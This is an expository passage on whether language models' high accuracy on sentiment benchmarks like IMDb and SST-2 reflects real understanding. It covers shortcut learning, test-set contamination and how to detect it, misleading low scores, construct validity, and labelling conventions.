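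Looking inside a model can give more direct evidence. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted names in a classifier's training texts so that the names gave away the label. It traced the effect to attention heads, which carry information between words, in the model's later layers. These heads focused on the name and changed the prediction. Disabling them greatly reduced the effect and left the rest of the classification mostly intact. A model will evidently use a name if it predicts the label in the training data, as Maas and colleagues feared when they put different films in IMDb's training and test sets.

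None of these studies tested one of the strongest models of 2026 on edited film reviews. The existing results make simple word counting an unlikely explanation for scores above 93%, but they don't show how well current models would handle sentences in which the obvious words suggest the wrong sentiment.

### Contamination

A model could also score well because of contamination, meaning that its training data included test items or their labels. A model can learn the answers for IMDb even without the benchmark's public files, because the website shows reviewers' star ratings next to their reviews. GLUE keeps its SST-2 test labels private, but the original treebank includes labels for the same 1,821 sentences.

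Researchers have several ways to look for contamination:

- With access to the training data, they can search it for long runs of words that also occur in test items. Companies rarely give outsiders that access, and the search misses paraphrases and translations.
- They can give the model the first half of a review and ask for the rest. A word-for-word continuation is strong evidence that it memorised the review. Failure proves little, because a model may retain a label without being able to recite the text.
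- They can measure how probable the model finds the test items in their published order and in a shuffled order. A clear preference for the published order suggests that it has seen the file.
- They can compare its accuracy on the benchmark with its accuracy on similar texts written after its training data end.
- They can edit items so that the label changes, as in a contrast set. A memorised answer will then be wrong.

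To check IMDb against newer texts, Castro-González, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Cheap Learning*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 855 film reviews written after GPT-3.5's training data end. Macro F1 ranged from 0.87 to 0.94. Krugmann and Hartmann's headphone reviews from 2022 also gave no sign that these two models did worse on new text.

Simple arithmetic shows what these figures imply for the gap between film reviews and tweets. If a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the items and has an accuracy of a on the rest, then

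score = m + (1 − m) × a.

If film reviews were as hard for ChatGPT as tweets, a would be 0.694. The model would then have had to memorise 81% of the IMDb test items to score 94.2%, and it would score about 69% on new film reviews. Its actual scores on new reviews are much higher. If the lowest of them, 0.87, is the model's true level, contamination added about 7 points to its IMDb score, and if the highest is, contamination added almost nothing. In either case, contamination doesn't explain most of the 25-point gap between IMDb and tweets. This estimate is rough because it compares F1 with accuracy and because the new reviews may differ from IMDb's in difficulty or label balance.

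Contamination matters more for ranking models than for judging whether a model can classify film reviews. By the formula, a model with a true accuracy of 95% that has memorised 40% of the answers will score 97%. The extra two points barely change the estimate of its ability, but they could place it above several better models.

These checks cover models from 2023. The benchmarks and the edited reviews, which have been public since 2019, have had more chances to enter the training data of newer models. New test items are easy to find for IMDb because each new review comes with a star rating, but for SST-2 researchers would have to pay annotators to rate new sentences with the original slider.

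### When a low score is misleading

Inferring a lack of understanding from a low score can be just as wrong. Liu and colleagues asked whether language models understand sentiment or only replicate patterns from their training data, and concluded from the low scores in their test that the models need better training. GPT-4 classified 65% of the IMDb reviews correctly in that test. *LlamBERT* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4 scored 96.4% on the same dataset without any solved examples. A model that did not understand film reviews could hardly reach 96.4%, so the 65% probably reflects how Liu and colleagues matched replies to labels.

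A model may also read texts well but put the boundary between labels in the wrong place. In the *LlamBERT* tests, the smallest Llama 2 chat model scored 75.3% on IMDb with no solved examples, 89.8% with one and 93.9% with two. It had labelled too many reviews positive, and negative examples corrected this. Two examples can't teach a model what thousands of words mean, so it must already have had most of the skill. With three examples its accuracy fell to 87.3%, probably because the prompt had become too long for the model.

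Strict scoring can also hide a model's understanding. In some of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested, a model must find each aspect of a product that a review mentions and the opinion about it. An answer counts only if both match the gold label exactly. A model that correctly reports a complaint about the "battery" gets no credit if the gold label has "battery life". They found that large models did worse than small fine-tuned ones on such tasks, but the small models had learned where an aspect's name begins and ends from thousands of examples.

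A low score is better evidence of a missing skill if people agree on the answers, the text contains everything needed to find them, and the model still fails when researchers change the prompt and the scoring method. BERT's failures on "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" come close to this standard, because the answer is clear to any reader and scoring doesn't require extracting a label from a written reply.

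### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with personality and intelligence tests, which they can't check against a direct measurement. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language model benchmarks and distinguishes several kinds of evidence for it. The table applies these to film-review benchmarks.

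| Kind of validity | What to check | IMDb and SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks like a test of sentiment | Yes |
| Content | It covers all the important parts of the skill | No neutral texts, and other words often make negation unnecessary |
| Convergent | Models that do well on it also do well on other sentiment tests | Doubtful: Flan-UL2 beat ChatGPT on both and lost by 22 points on tweets |
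| Discriminant | Its scores differ from scores on tests of other skills | Needs scores on unrelated tests |
| Criterion | Its scores predict an outcome of interest, such as accuracy on a company's own messages | Depends on the messages |

Convergent and discriminant validity have to be considered together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that benchmarks for the same ability should share a signal beyond their individual errors. A simple statistical model of this idea, called a latent factor model, is

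score of model i on benchmark j = baseline for j + (weight of j × ability of i) + error.

The ability is never observed. Researchers estimate it from the way scores on several benchmarks rise and fall together across many models.

Larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on two sentiment benchmarks can rise together without measuring sentiment in particular. Suppose that, across 40 models, IMDb scores have a correlation of 0.6 with scores on tweets, and both have a correlation of 0.6 with arithmetic scores. The two sentiment tests may then share nothing except general ability, so the correlation between them is not good evidence that both measure sentiment.

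When most models score between 93% and 97% on IMDb, and the margin of error on 500 reviews is about 2 points, much of the difference between them is noise. Their IMDb scores will therefore correlate weakly with their scores on any other test, even if both tests measure the same skill. Edited reviews and tests of negation would probably spread the scores out more, which would make the correlations easier to interpret.

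### Understanding or agreement with a convention

The best argument that a high score can indicate understanding relies on many different tests. Suppose a model does well on original and edited reviews, negation, ironic tweets, texts with two targets, and reviews written after its training. A different shortcut could explain each result, but a single explanation for all of them would have to be that the model responds correctly to negation, irony, target and context, which is what understanding means in the practical sense. People judge a student's understanding similarly, by asking questions that rote learning would not cover.

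Passing varied tests is stronger evidence of understanding than passing similar ones. Suppose a model that relies on shortcuts has a 50% chance of passing each test, and a model that understands sentiment has a 95% chance. Passing one test then favours understanding by 1.9 to 1, and passing five independent tests favours it by 1.9⁵, or about 25 to 1. But if the same shortcut works on all five, passing them is hardly better evidence than passing one.

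The opposing argument is that each of these tests still measures agreement with somebody's labeling rule. For example, a calm report of bad news can be labeled negative in SemEval but neutral in MELD, so a model that gives the same answer both times is marked wrong on at least one. Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by teaching it the rule without improving its understanding of the text. Using more benchmarks doesn't fully solve this, because researchers with similar ideas about sentiment wrote the rules for most of them, including the edited reviews and the templates.

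This argument is convincing for borderline texts but much less so for clear ones. In IMDb, a review is labelled positive if the reviewer gave the film a high rating. Without a shortcut, a model can apply that rule to an unfamiliar review only by working out whether the reviewer liked the film, so its agreement with the rule is evidence of understanding. The labelling convention matters most for the last few points of accuracy on film reviews, but for a much larger share of the score on tweets and dialogue, where many labels depend on the rules for news, moods and missing context.

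The two accounts predict different results in at least three situations.

| Situation | If the model understands the texts | If it has only learned a convention |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives a new labelling rule | Only the answers that the new rule affects change | Many answers still follow the old rule |
| The model makes mistakes | Most are on texts that people disagree about | Many are on unusual texts that people find easy |
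| The prompt asks who feels what, and about whom | The replies fit the label | The replies often contradict the label |

The evidence so far is mixed on whether accuracy shows that a model understands sentiment. When Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of political labels, Mistral-7B followed the new definition in only 11% of cases. But the two larger models in Burnham's test matched people's stance labels much better when the prompt asked for stance instead of sentiment, so they could at least partly switch from sentiment to stance. BERT was wrong on only 2.5% of the SST-2 sentences on which five people agreed, yet it failed most of the templates that put the negation at the end.

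A direct test would have a strong current model label a few hundred tweets under three rules: by the writer's emotion, by the writer's stance on a named target, and by whether the event is good or bad for the people involved. A different group of people would label the same tweets under each rule. If the model's labels changed between rules on the same tweets where the people's labels did, it would be hard to argue that the model had only learned one convention. If it gave nearly the same labels under all three rules, even high accuracy under one of them would be weak evidence that it understood the tweets.
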